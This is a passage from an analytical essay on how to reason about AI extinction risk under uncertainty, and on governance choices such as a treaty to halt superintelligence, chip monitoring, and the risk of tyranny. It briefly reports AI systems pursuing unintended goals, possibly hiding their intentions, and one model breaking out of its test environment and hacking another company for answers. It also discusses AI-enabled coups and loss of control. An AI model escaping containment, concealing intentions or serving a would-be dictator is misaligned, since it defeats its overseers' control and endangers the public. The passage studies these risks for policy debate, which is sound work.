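Cowen treats extinction as too uncertain to affect the choice between the planes, but he settles that choice with a forecast about an equally unprecedented political danger. He expects that China would lead if America waited, that this would be worse, and that no international agreement is possible. He allows that people can predict the short run imperfectly, and a Chinese lead might come soon enough to count. But by his own account, nobody can predict whether that lead would turn out worse over several decades. His evidence against cooperation is that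 governments can't revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. Yet governments that failed to agree on the Baruch Plan in 1946 signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968.

### The alien starship

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He argues that if astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would be reassured by being unable to predict what it would do.

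Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume the risk is low until someone gives us a strong reason not to. Alexander answers that the rate depends on what we count. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But a more intelligent human species has appeared about a dozen times, and by his account it wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

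More careful counting doesn't help, because the result depends on which past cases are counted. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if *k* out of *n* past cases ended in disaster, the probability for the next case is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That probability is 1/102, or about 1 percent, if the past cases are inventions, and 13/14, or about 93 percent, if they are human species. Alexander's comparison with human species is weak because an older species may sometimes have evolved into the newer one, and none of them designed its successor. The inventions are also a poor comparison, because none of them could think.

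Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. But the number of outcomes doesn't determine the risk, because some are likelier than others. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or long dead. If he listed 100 outcomes, treated them as equally likely, and had the aliens kill us in only one, he would put the risk at 1 percent, and he could halve it by inventing another hundred. Extinction could also result from many different scenarios of the kind Cowen has in mind. If there are 1,000 detailed futures, each with a probability of 0.1 percent, and everyone dies in 200 of them, the chance of extinction is 20 percent even though each scenario is improbable.

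Alexander also rejects the idea that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. He recalls that early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did.

These replies defeat any argument that ignorance implies safety, but much of Cowen's case doesn't depend on such an argument. He expected great upheavals and thought the good would outweigh the bad. Alexander doesn't discuss China or the claim that stability is ending anyway, so he leaves the governance forecast unchallenged.

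### Whether total ignorance means 50 percent

Alexander himself claimed that if we know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", we should give it a probability of 50 percent. This applies the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give alternatives equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them.

The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how we divide up the alternatives. If the question is whether AI will cause extinction, the principle gives 50 percent. If the alternatives are extinction, permanent tyranny and neither, each gets a third. If we ask about extinction and permanent tyranny separately, each gets 50 percent, which leaves no chance of anything better. Dates cause the same problem. Someone who gives extinction a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by 2100 has ruled it out for the fifty years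 in between.

A participant in *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024*, a thread on the forum The Motte, found another version. If there are 100 bloxors and each independently has a 50 percent chance of being greeblic, the chance that at least 70 are greeblic is only about 0.004 percent. A person who claimed to know nothing about bloxors would then be almost certain that fewer than 70 are greeblic.

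Another participant suggested treating the share of greeblic bloxors as unknown. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, each bloxor still has a 50 percent chance of being greeblic, but the chance that 70 or more are greeblic rises to 31/101, or about 31 percent. This is a better model, but it requires choosing whether every total or every combination of bloxors is equally likely, and someone ignorant of bloxors has no basis for choosing. According to the same thread, Alexander answered that the 50 percent rule applies only to elementary statements, not compound ones. But someone who doesn't know what a bloxor is can hardly tell which statements about bloxors are elementary.

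Alexander later kept the 50 percent rule but said that nobody is totally ignorant about AI, which makes the problem less important there (*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, 2024). We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent in 2023 and, for this century, at 20 percent in 2024. Because those figures come from weighing arguments, the rule about bloxors can't justify them, and they need a separate defence.

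He also points out that a probability doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. We might give 50 percent to heads both on a fair coin and on a coin that we suspect is biased in an unknown direction. Treating the coins alike is fine for a single bet that we have to make now, but the difference matters more when we can wait and learn more first. Someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses will lower their estimate for heads only from 50 to about 49.5 percent if the next toss is tails. Someone who has seen no tosses, and considers every possible bias equally likely, will lower it from 50 to 33 percent. Two governments that both put the risk from AI at 10 percent could therefore reasonably act differently if one expects to learn much more from another year of research.

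### Estimates and the case against restrictions

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability estimate, and that all three fail for AI.

An inductive estimate relies on the record of similar events. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20 percent depending on which past drivers it counts, but it would still be accurate enough to set a price. For AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent system, or whether they would lose control of it.

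A deductive estimate relies on a trustworthy model. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective estimates of AI extinction risk "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they don't think a forecaster's good track record makes them any more reliable. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports less than 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the other is better using logarithmic scoring, and about a trillion using the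 Brier score. A forecaster could therefore report one-in-a-million dangers as 1 percent dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing.

They suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. Logarithmic scoring may also push estimates up because it heavily penalizes forecasters for giving a very low probability to an event that then happens, although no one could be penalized after extinction.

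In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson disputes the claim that history is no guide. He divides extinction from AI into steps that have precedents. Computers already surpass people at chess, existing AI systems sometimes pursue goals their designers didn't intend, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. He proposes estimating the probability of each step and multiplying them.

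This makes an estimate easier to criticize but may not narrow it much. Suppose the chance of building superintelligence is between 50 and 95 percent, the chance that it has harmful goals is between 5 and 60 percent, and the chance that it then kills everyone is between 1 and 50 percent. The product ranges from 0.025 to 28.5 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also say that restrictions would probably make extinction more likely.

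A reader commenting on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked whether policies shouldn't have to do some good if the risk is high. This objection is the most serious problem with the essay's position. Leaving companies free to build what they like is also a policy, and it is a good one only if the danger is below some break-even probability. That condition still applies when people refuse to estimate the danger, but then nobody checks whether the existing policy meets it.

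Another commenter raised a difficulty for both sides. Astronomers can say how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Officials need to know how much a particular restriction would change the risk, and they can't work that out from an estimate of the total risk.

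### Policies for two different futures

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose policies that don't depend on probability estimates. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and worry more about inequality, surveillance and concentrated power than about extinction. They admit that the two sets of dangers require opposite defences. Restricting AI to a few closely watched developers would make control easier if superintelligence is coming, but would give those developers too much power if it isn't.

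Their answer is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it can't predict. They describe three groups of measures as worth taking whatever happens:

- protecting institutions such as a free press
- building up knowledge and expertise, for example by funding research on AI risks and making developers disclose more
- setting up direct defences, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reports of accidents

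A fourth group of measures is a gamble. It includes encouraging competition and releasing "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

The first three groups are sensible under almost any view of AI and restrict freedom little. But the recommendation to go ahead with the fourth makes sense only if superintelligence is fairly unlikely, or if there will be enough warning to change course. Accepting either condition is a judgement about probability, even without a number. Changing course could also be impossible, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

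*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the label "normal" because gradual effects don't show that AI belongs in the same category as earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reject historical comparisons as a way to estimate the risk of extinction, but rely on one when they expect AI to spread as electricity did.

The practical case against restrictions is stronger. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that limiting who has powerful AI would gain only a few months, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best private ones. To gain more time, governments would have to control which models and research people can publish, and each new technology would bring demands for more power. The paper concedes that limits on access may help for a short time, and that American governments have so far done little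 to build resilience. The second concession weakens the paper's comparison of restrictions with resilience, because governments that reject restrictions may not build resilience either.

### Inside views and Knightian norms

Some of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by a probability, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo explains in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Some people report an "inside view", the probability based on their own picture of the world. Others follow "Knightian norms" and adjust that figure for whatever their picture may have left out. For example, they might put the chance that humans and aliens cooperate at 10 or 30 percent even if they can't imagine any future in which that happens.

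Ngo's reason for adjusting is that people often lack the right concepts. Someone guessing two hundred years ago which science would be moving fastest in 2023 could have considered every science then known and never thought of computing. When one person gives AI a 90 percent chance of causing catastrophe, a listener who follows Knightian norms hears a claim to superhuman foresight, and the two argue about forecasting instead of AI. Ngo recommends saying "I see very few plausible ways for us to survive", which both can discuss.

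Adjusting for what we may have missed doesn't always lower an estimate. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, and there is a 30 percent chance that the model is badly wrong. If the risk in that case is 5 percent, the total is about 65 percent, and if it is 50 percent, the total is 78 percent. As in the formula from Ord and his colleagues, the total depends heavily on the risk if the model is wrong.

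Ngo thinks the clearest report would have three parts, such as 30 percent for catastrophe, 20 percent against, and 50 percent for "something I can't conceive of". In practice, people add the unknown part to one of the others, depending on which side they think has to prove its case. Ngo calls this unprincipled. Given the same beliefs, someone who wants proof of danger reports a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, while someone who wants proof of safety reports a 20 percent chance of avoiding it, which sounds like an 80 percent chance of catastrophe.

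Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that Knightian uncertainty needs special treatment. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares (2014) argues against a rule that picks the option whose lowest expected value, across a range of probabilities, is highest. In his example, a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B.

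| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (expected gain $3) | $2 for certain |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (expected gain $5) | $10 for certain |

The lowest expected gain is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so the supposedly cautious rule picks A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Soares himself says that a person who hates large losses should already have counted them as worse than their dollar value. A defender of the rule could say the same, so the example is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. It still shows that the rule protects people only from unknown odds and doesn't limit how much they gamble on known ones.

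The rule can also be too cautious. If a tennis match is over and a fan thinks the right probability that Anabel won is either 0 or 100 percent, the rule requires the fan to refuse a bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one. Soares thinks the underlying mistake is to treat uncertainty as a feature of the world rather than of our minds. He argues that we have to bet on our best guess because doing nothing is also a choice.

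*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* adds that a probability can be right even if we have no procedure for finding it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both points. A private person can act on a best guess, but a government has to justify its guess to the people it restricts.

### Who has to prove what

Writers who agree that the danger is unmeasurable disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Tokson recommends maximin where a technology poses a serious risk of catastrophe, which puts the burden on developers. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules can't prevent harms nobody can foresee, and prefers to rely on insurance and compensation afterwards. Her proposal suits accidents but not extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Tokson's example is a Californian bill with basic safety requirements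 for the most advanced models. By Sunstein's test, maximin suits that bill much better than it suits a restriction that might itself end in tyranny, because the bill would cost fairly little.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because restrictions take away freedom. That is a moral principle, and a good one for most laws. But some reasonable people reject the belief that a new AI system won't kill everyone, and a developer who acts on that belief puts people at risk without asking them. Democracies already place the burden differently in different fields. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while an author doesn't have to show that a book is harmless.

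One commenter on Ngo's post took Cowen to mean that our civilization has prospered by being optimistic about the unknown and should carry on. Cowen's default does have a long record of success, but that record comes from inventions where people survived to correct their mistakes.

The "maximality" rule for vague probabilities, which Andreas Mogensen discusses in *Maximal Cluelessness*, also gives no guidance here. Under this rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better under every probability in the range. If the break-even probability of extinction is 5 percent and the plausible range runs from 0.1 to 20 percent, both going ahead and holding back are permissible.

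The burden of proof therefore has to depend on what each side proposes to do. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a restriction needs stronger justification if it takes effect before any harm has occurred, falls on people who haven't caused the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Similar tests could apply to developers, who should need stronger justification if a system could do irreversible harm or endanger people who never agreed to the risk. By these tests, officials would need little proof to make companies report accidents. They would need far more to justify a permanent worldwide ban enforced by a powerful body, as would a company that wanted to release a system nobody could switch off.

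## A treaty to halt superintelligence: extinction against tyranny

The most direct way to avoid extinction from AI would be to stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at every mental task. A ban would have to cover the whole world and might last for decades, so critics fear that the powers needed to enforce it would lead to tyranny. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed a treaty setting out how a ban might work, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They admitted that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but judged that risk smaller than the one the world already faces.

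They point out that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and argue that governments don't accept anything like those odds from nuclear power. The superforecasters' figure was far lower. The case for a treaty holds if the probability is above the break-even point, even if we don't know it exactly. But that point depends on how much the treaty would reduce the chance of extinction and raise the chance of tyranny.

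### Chips, inspectors and banned research

Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The treaty would use this to limit training. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is lower than what companies have already used. People could keep using existing models.

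The countries in the treaty would track new chips and search for existing ones through supply records, intelligence and electricity use. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster couldn't break the limit quickly. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do much of the checking.

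Limits on chips alone are not enough, because better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After three years, inspectors would have to monitor clusters 27 times smaller, which would mean single chips. The treaty would therefore ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, while allowing narrower work such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers and could track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research.

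Countries outside the treaty would find it hard to buy AI chips. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project by other means, presumably including sabotage or force.

The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council, and each would have a veto. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto over atomic weapons. Keeping the veto makes this treaty much less like a world government, since neither power could use the treaty against the other. It also weakens the treaty, because either power could block a surprise inspection, including one of its own sites. Other countries would have less protection, because nobody else on the council could stop the two governments if they agreed to abuse the treaty.

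The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting them, including years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to develop it cautiously.

### Four possible courses

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier paper by two members of the same team, describes four courses governments might follow, including a halt, and rates the dangers of each.

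| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| National project: the American government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage: countries slow one another down by threatening attacks on AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

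The ratings are the judgements of the two researchers, who favour a halt. If the ratings are right, a halt carries no more risk of lock-in than leaving companies alone and less of every other danger, so nobody would have to choose between extinction and tyranny.

Scher and his co-authors went further in the treaty proposal six months later, writing that the current path carries "far greater" authoritarian risk. The table supports this only if the light-touch approach doesn't last. Barnett and Scher expect governments to take more control of AI as it becomes important to armies and economies, so they don't expect it to last. The current path could then turn into a national project, which they rate worse for lock-in than a halt. Their case therefore depends partly on a political forecast, as Cowen's did.

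### A pause that nobody ends

Some moratoriums on technology are short, such as the one biologists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms, but others become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which later became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the MIRI team) used these examples to argue that a pause in AI might never end. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

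Matthew Barnett expected governments to extend even a temporary pause. An AI system might hide its intentions, so developers who had to prove their systems safe could fail to do so for decades. Computing power would also build up while nobody was allowed to use it for training. A longer pause would lead to a bigger jump in AI ability when it ended, and governments would be more reluctant to end it. The MIRI conditions would be hard to meet for the same reasons.

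Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, wants a moratorium instead of a pause (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). A pause suggests that development will resume by itself, while a moratorium continues until someone makes a compelling case for lifting it, which is the default that Matthew Barnett fears. Even a 1 percent chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, and Ord thinks people who impose risks like that on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. He adds that it would be extraordinarily hard to justify building superintelligence if less than half of humanity thought it desirable.

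Matthew Barnett uses the bans on human cloning as evidence that a moratorium can last indefinitely. Ord points out that scientists have not cloned people even though nobody monitors every laboratory, because most of them don't want to. If both are right, an indefinite ban doesn't always need a police state. But human cloning offers a country little money or military power, and superintelligence might offer a great deal of both. Moral disapproval would help to enforce an AI ban but probably wouldn't be enough on its own.

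### How much surveillance a ban would need

Matthew Barnett thought any country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined. Governments have failed to close tax havens, even though a country gains much less by being one. He also expected the ban to become harder to enforce as computing got cheaper. He estimated that about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023, should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, they would cost about $4,000 by 2043. He concluded that only a "global police state" could plausibly sustain a pause for more than a few decades, and compared it to the one in Bostrom's surveillance proposal.

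His estimate of 10²⁴ operations equals the MIRI limit. If he is right, people could one day train human-level AI within that limit, unless governments lowered it or stopped researchers from finding the necessary methods.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposes a pause in AI development. She doubts that governments could ever establish a worldwide pause, and she thinks the powers needed to enforce one would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. She expects a pause in only some countries to backfire. Research would move to places with looser rules, and countries that had paused might be tempted to attack those that hadn't. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so AI might advance very suddenly once the pause ended.

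The MIRI treaty partly addresses this, because it would apply worldwide and stop work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring people's home computers would be wrong, and they want to restrict research partly so that it never becomes necessary. The dispute is therefore about whether governments can stop progress in training methods by watching tens of thousands of specialists. That would be far less intrusive than making everyone on Earth wear a camera, but less reliable than watching data centres, because a few people with ordinary computers might discover a better method.

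The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, examined this problem in a 2026 essay. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a leading developer paused and everyone else's methods improved at that rate, a rogue group with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent a disaster for at least a few years mainly by controlling chips. But he says governments would need surveillance that is "extremely scary in itself" to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing secret research.

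The risk of bad governance therefore depends heavily on how long the ban lasts. A ban of a few years could rely mostly on monitoring data centres, but one lasting several decades would probably require monitoring people as well.

The benefits of delay also change with time. Carlsmith puts other threats to humanity's future, such as engineered pandemics, at about 0.1 percent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove those threats, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. (Bostrom has modelled a similar trade-off for people alive today.) If enforcing the ban also adds a 0.5 percent yearly chance of permanent tyranny, and such a tyranny is as bad as extinction, each year of delay has to lower the risk from AI by more than 0.6 points. Safety research might easily achieve that in the first few years, while the simplest discoveries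 remain to be made, but later gains would probably be smaller as the surveillance became more intrusive.

The gains also depend on what researchers are allowed to study. Belrose argues that people learn to control AI by working with it, so a pause would confine them to older models, from which they could learn little more. Carlsmith wants safety research on real systems to continue, with researchers allowed to move to more powerful systems as each stage proves safe. That would make the pause more useful, but inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from banned research.

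Matthew Barnett accepted that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, but in 2023 he thought the arguments for expecting a catastrophe were abstract, with little evidence from real AI systems. There is more evidence now. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for the answers. The incident weakens Barnett's objection because it is good evidence that developers can't reliably control their systems. But it doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent, which was his condition for accepting a police state.

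### Fear as a route to power

Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, argues that fear of catastrophe would bring about a world state. In an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, he likened the catastrophe to the biblical Armageddon and the world state to the Antichrist. Two books from the early 1900s had imagined a charismatic dictator taking over the world, but neither explained convincingly how he did it. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplies the missing explanation, because a dictator could now win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety".

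Thiel says people should worry about both dangers but much more about the world state, because nobody else worries about it. He thinks a world state would be especially bad because its citizens would have nowhere to escape to. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in 2025 he called Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

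The political claim doesn't depend on the theology. Frightened people do accept powers they would otherwise refuse, as Bostrom recognised. But a would-be dictator can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so the claim isn't evidence about how likely extinction is. Thiel's reason for putting the world state first, that people neglect that danger, is also weak. A neglected danger probably deserves more study, but neglect doesn't make it more likely.

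The best historical test also went against Thiel. In 1946, films warned the public to choose "one world or none", yet the superpowers failed to agree on the Baruch Plan despite the fear of nuclear war. Fear may more easily concentrate power within a country. A government could use fear of a foreign rival to justify taking over AI development and racing ahead without a treaty. Reason reports that Thiel sees the United States as a natural base both for a world state and for resistance to one.

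### Tyranny without a treaty

AI could help someone end the freedom of a world that carries on developing it, though critics often compare a ban with a world that does so and stays free. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought point out that people who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove that check.

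A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside a company could secretly make its AI systems loyal to one person before an army starts using them. The leaders of an AI project could keep its most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has similar concerns. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he thinks that one to three companies could take over nearly all jobs while choosing their systems' values in secret, and that slightly biased chatbots could swing elections without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would be in charge of it.

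All these scenarios require AI that obeys someone. Research that makes AI easier to control therefore lowers the risk of extinction but can raise the risk of tyranny. Suppose that a race to superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of ending in extinction, and that if it doesn't, whoever controls the AI has a 20 percent chance of taking power permanently. The chance of permanent tyranny is then 12 percent, which is 20 percent of the remaining 60. If better safety research lowers the chance of extinction to 10 percent, the chance of tyranny rises to 18 percent. The combined chance of extinction or tyranny still falls from 52 to 28 percent, but it would fall further if developers also spread control of AI more widely.

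Nobody has ever carried out such a coup, so these scenarios are as speculative as a treaty leading to a police state. They still show that continuing to develop AI, like halting it, could lead to bad governance. A halt would deny a would-be dictator the most powerful tools, though existing AI can help a government watch its citizens.

### When restraint concentrates power

Carlsmith supports restraint, but his greatest worry about it is that some forms could concentrate power dangerously. A company that drops out of the race doesn't concentrate power. Domestic regulation mostly doesn't either, because officials can approve AI systems without owning any, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. The danger is much greater if governments merge AI development into a single project, or if one country gains military supremacy and imposes restraint on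 everyone else.

International agreements can push governments towards a single project because rivals have no neutral regulator they would trust. To show that its next system was safe, an American company might have to reveal methods that an inspector could pass to China. If countries solved this by sharing all their research, they would have less reason to keep their projects separate.

A simple halt avoids the problem while it lasts, because nobody is asking for permission to build anything more powerful. But one of the MIRI team's possible conditions for ending the halt is a globally monitored development project. If no other project were allowed, the people running it might control the first superintelligence. The treaty's greatest governance risk could therefore come when the halt ends.

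Carlsmith also accepts that democracies might lose their lead in AI by slowing down, which could help authoritarian governments gain lasting dominance. He thinks advocates of restraint have been too quick to dismiss this risk. But it doesn't mean a country should race whatever its rivals do. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 percent chance of extinction and otherwise shapes the world as it likes. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival shapes the world. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent, and otherwise the result is somewhere between what each would choose.

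If the rival races, the country does better by racing too. If the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction. With extinction valued at zero, racing then has the higher expected value only if the country thinks a world it dominates is at least 1.8 times as good as a shared one. Each side therefore has a reason to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, which makes inspection valuable to both. But a leader who doesn't believe in the danger would race anyway.

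### Treaties that limit power

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, describes a deal between the United States and China designed to reduce the risks of both extinction and tyranny. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check what those companies were doing, so there would be no world regulator for anyone to capture. Developers would publish their training methods and the values they build into their systems. Companies in several countries could then reach similar levels of ability, and no single project would gain an overwhelming lead.

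The plan also includes a safeguard in case the deal fails. The United States would build new data centres in Mongolia, for example, and China would build some in Canada, where the other country could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Neither country could then use computing power gained during the deal to race faster afterwards.

Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. He thinks every alternative is worse, but by MIRI's reasoning a 15 percent chance is unacceptable. The two positions differ partly because Plan A lets AI grow much more powerful during the deal, reaching the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s.

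Features that make tyranny less likely can weaken protection against extinction:

| Feature | How it limits power | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Governments have to justify renewing the ban | Developers can wait for it to end, whether or not AI is safe |
| Veto for each major power | Neither can use the treaty against the other | Either can block an inspection of its own sites |
| Monitoring of large chip clusters only | Most people and home computers escape surveillance | Inspectors may miss research into better methods |
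| Published research | Companies can't easily hide what their systems value | Groups outside the treaty learn how to build more powerful AI |
| Several separate developers | Nobody has a monopoly on advanced AI | More projects could lose control of a system |

Carlsmith suggests expiry dates, along with openness and oversight by several independent bodies, to keep the institutions of restraint from becoming permanent. Ord's moratorium would instead continue until someone justified lifting it. The two ideas are compatible if they apply to different parts of the treaty. The limit on training could stay in force until there was good evidence that AI was safe, while the power to interview researchers lapsed every few years unless governments renewed it. Officials would then have to defend their most dangerous powers regularly, but a missed vote wouldn't lift the limit on training.

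Monitoring can be narrow too. The MIRI team chose the 16-chip limit partly so that ordinary people would rarely exceed it. Inspectors would need to know only what kind of work the chips were doing, not what was in a company's files. These protections would weaken if better methods made smaller clusters dangerous, so they depend on the research ban or on the treaty lasting a fairly short time.

The two governments would also have to want the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the lead, a difficulty the Baruch Plan had also met. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American methods and time to catch up, and Washington would probably refuse for that reason. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

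### Where governments stand

As of December 2026, no treaty to halt superintelligence is in force, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to stop developing it. Much of the pressure for a ban has come from outside government. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, called for a ban until there was both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and strong public support for building it. A few months later, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a member of Britain's upper house, urged Britain to lead a pause, but he was giving his own view and not the government's.

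Ord expects leaders to become more willing to accept a treaty as AI improves, because they will see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it. He also thinks people give up on verification too early. Wiblin recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually found they could saw bombers in half and leave the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to photograph. Rivals could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in a similar way.

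Waiting for that willingness is risky. Scher and colleagues warn that every year of delay puts more chips into the world and reduces the number needed to train a dangerous system. They therefore propose starting with small steps, such as sharing information and building trust, and adding stricter controls later. Governments that act only once the danger is obvious may need much more intrusive powers than a treaty would need now.

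## The same choice under different decision rules

A government deciding whether to join such a treaty has to choose while uncertain about the dangers, and people who agree about the dangers can still disagree about how to make that choice. The calculation is simplest with exact numbers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supplied them for one version of the question: how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting, for people alive today, in return for the medical advances that superintelligence might bring.

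### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence worked as intended, he thinks it could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. That gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

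(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal.

His 40 years is life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age of the world's population, just over 30, rounded down. This is crude, because people who have already reached 30 will on average live past 73, but correcting it hardly changes the cut-off, which is still 96 percent with 50 years instead of 40. The 1,400 matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

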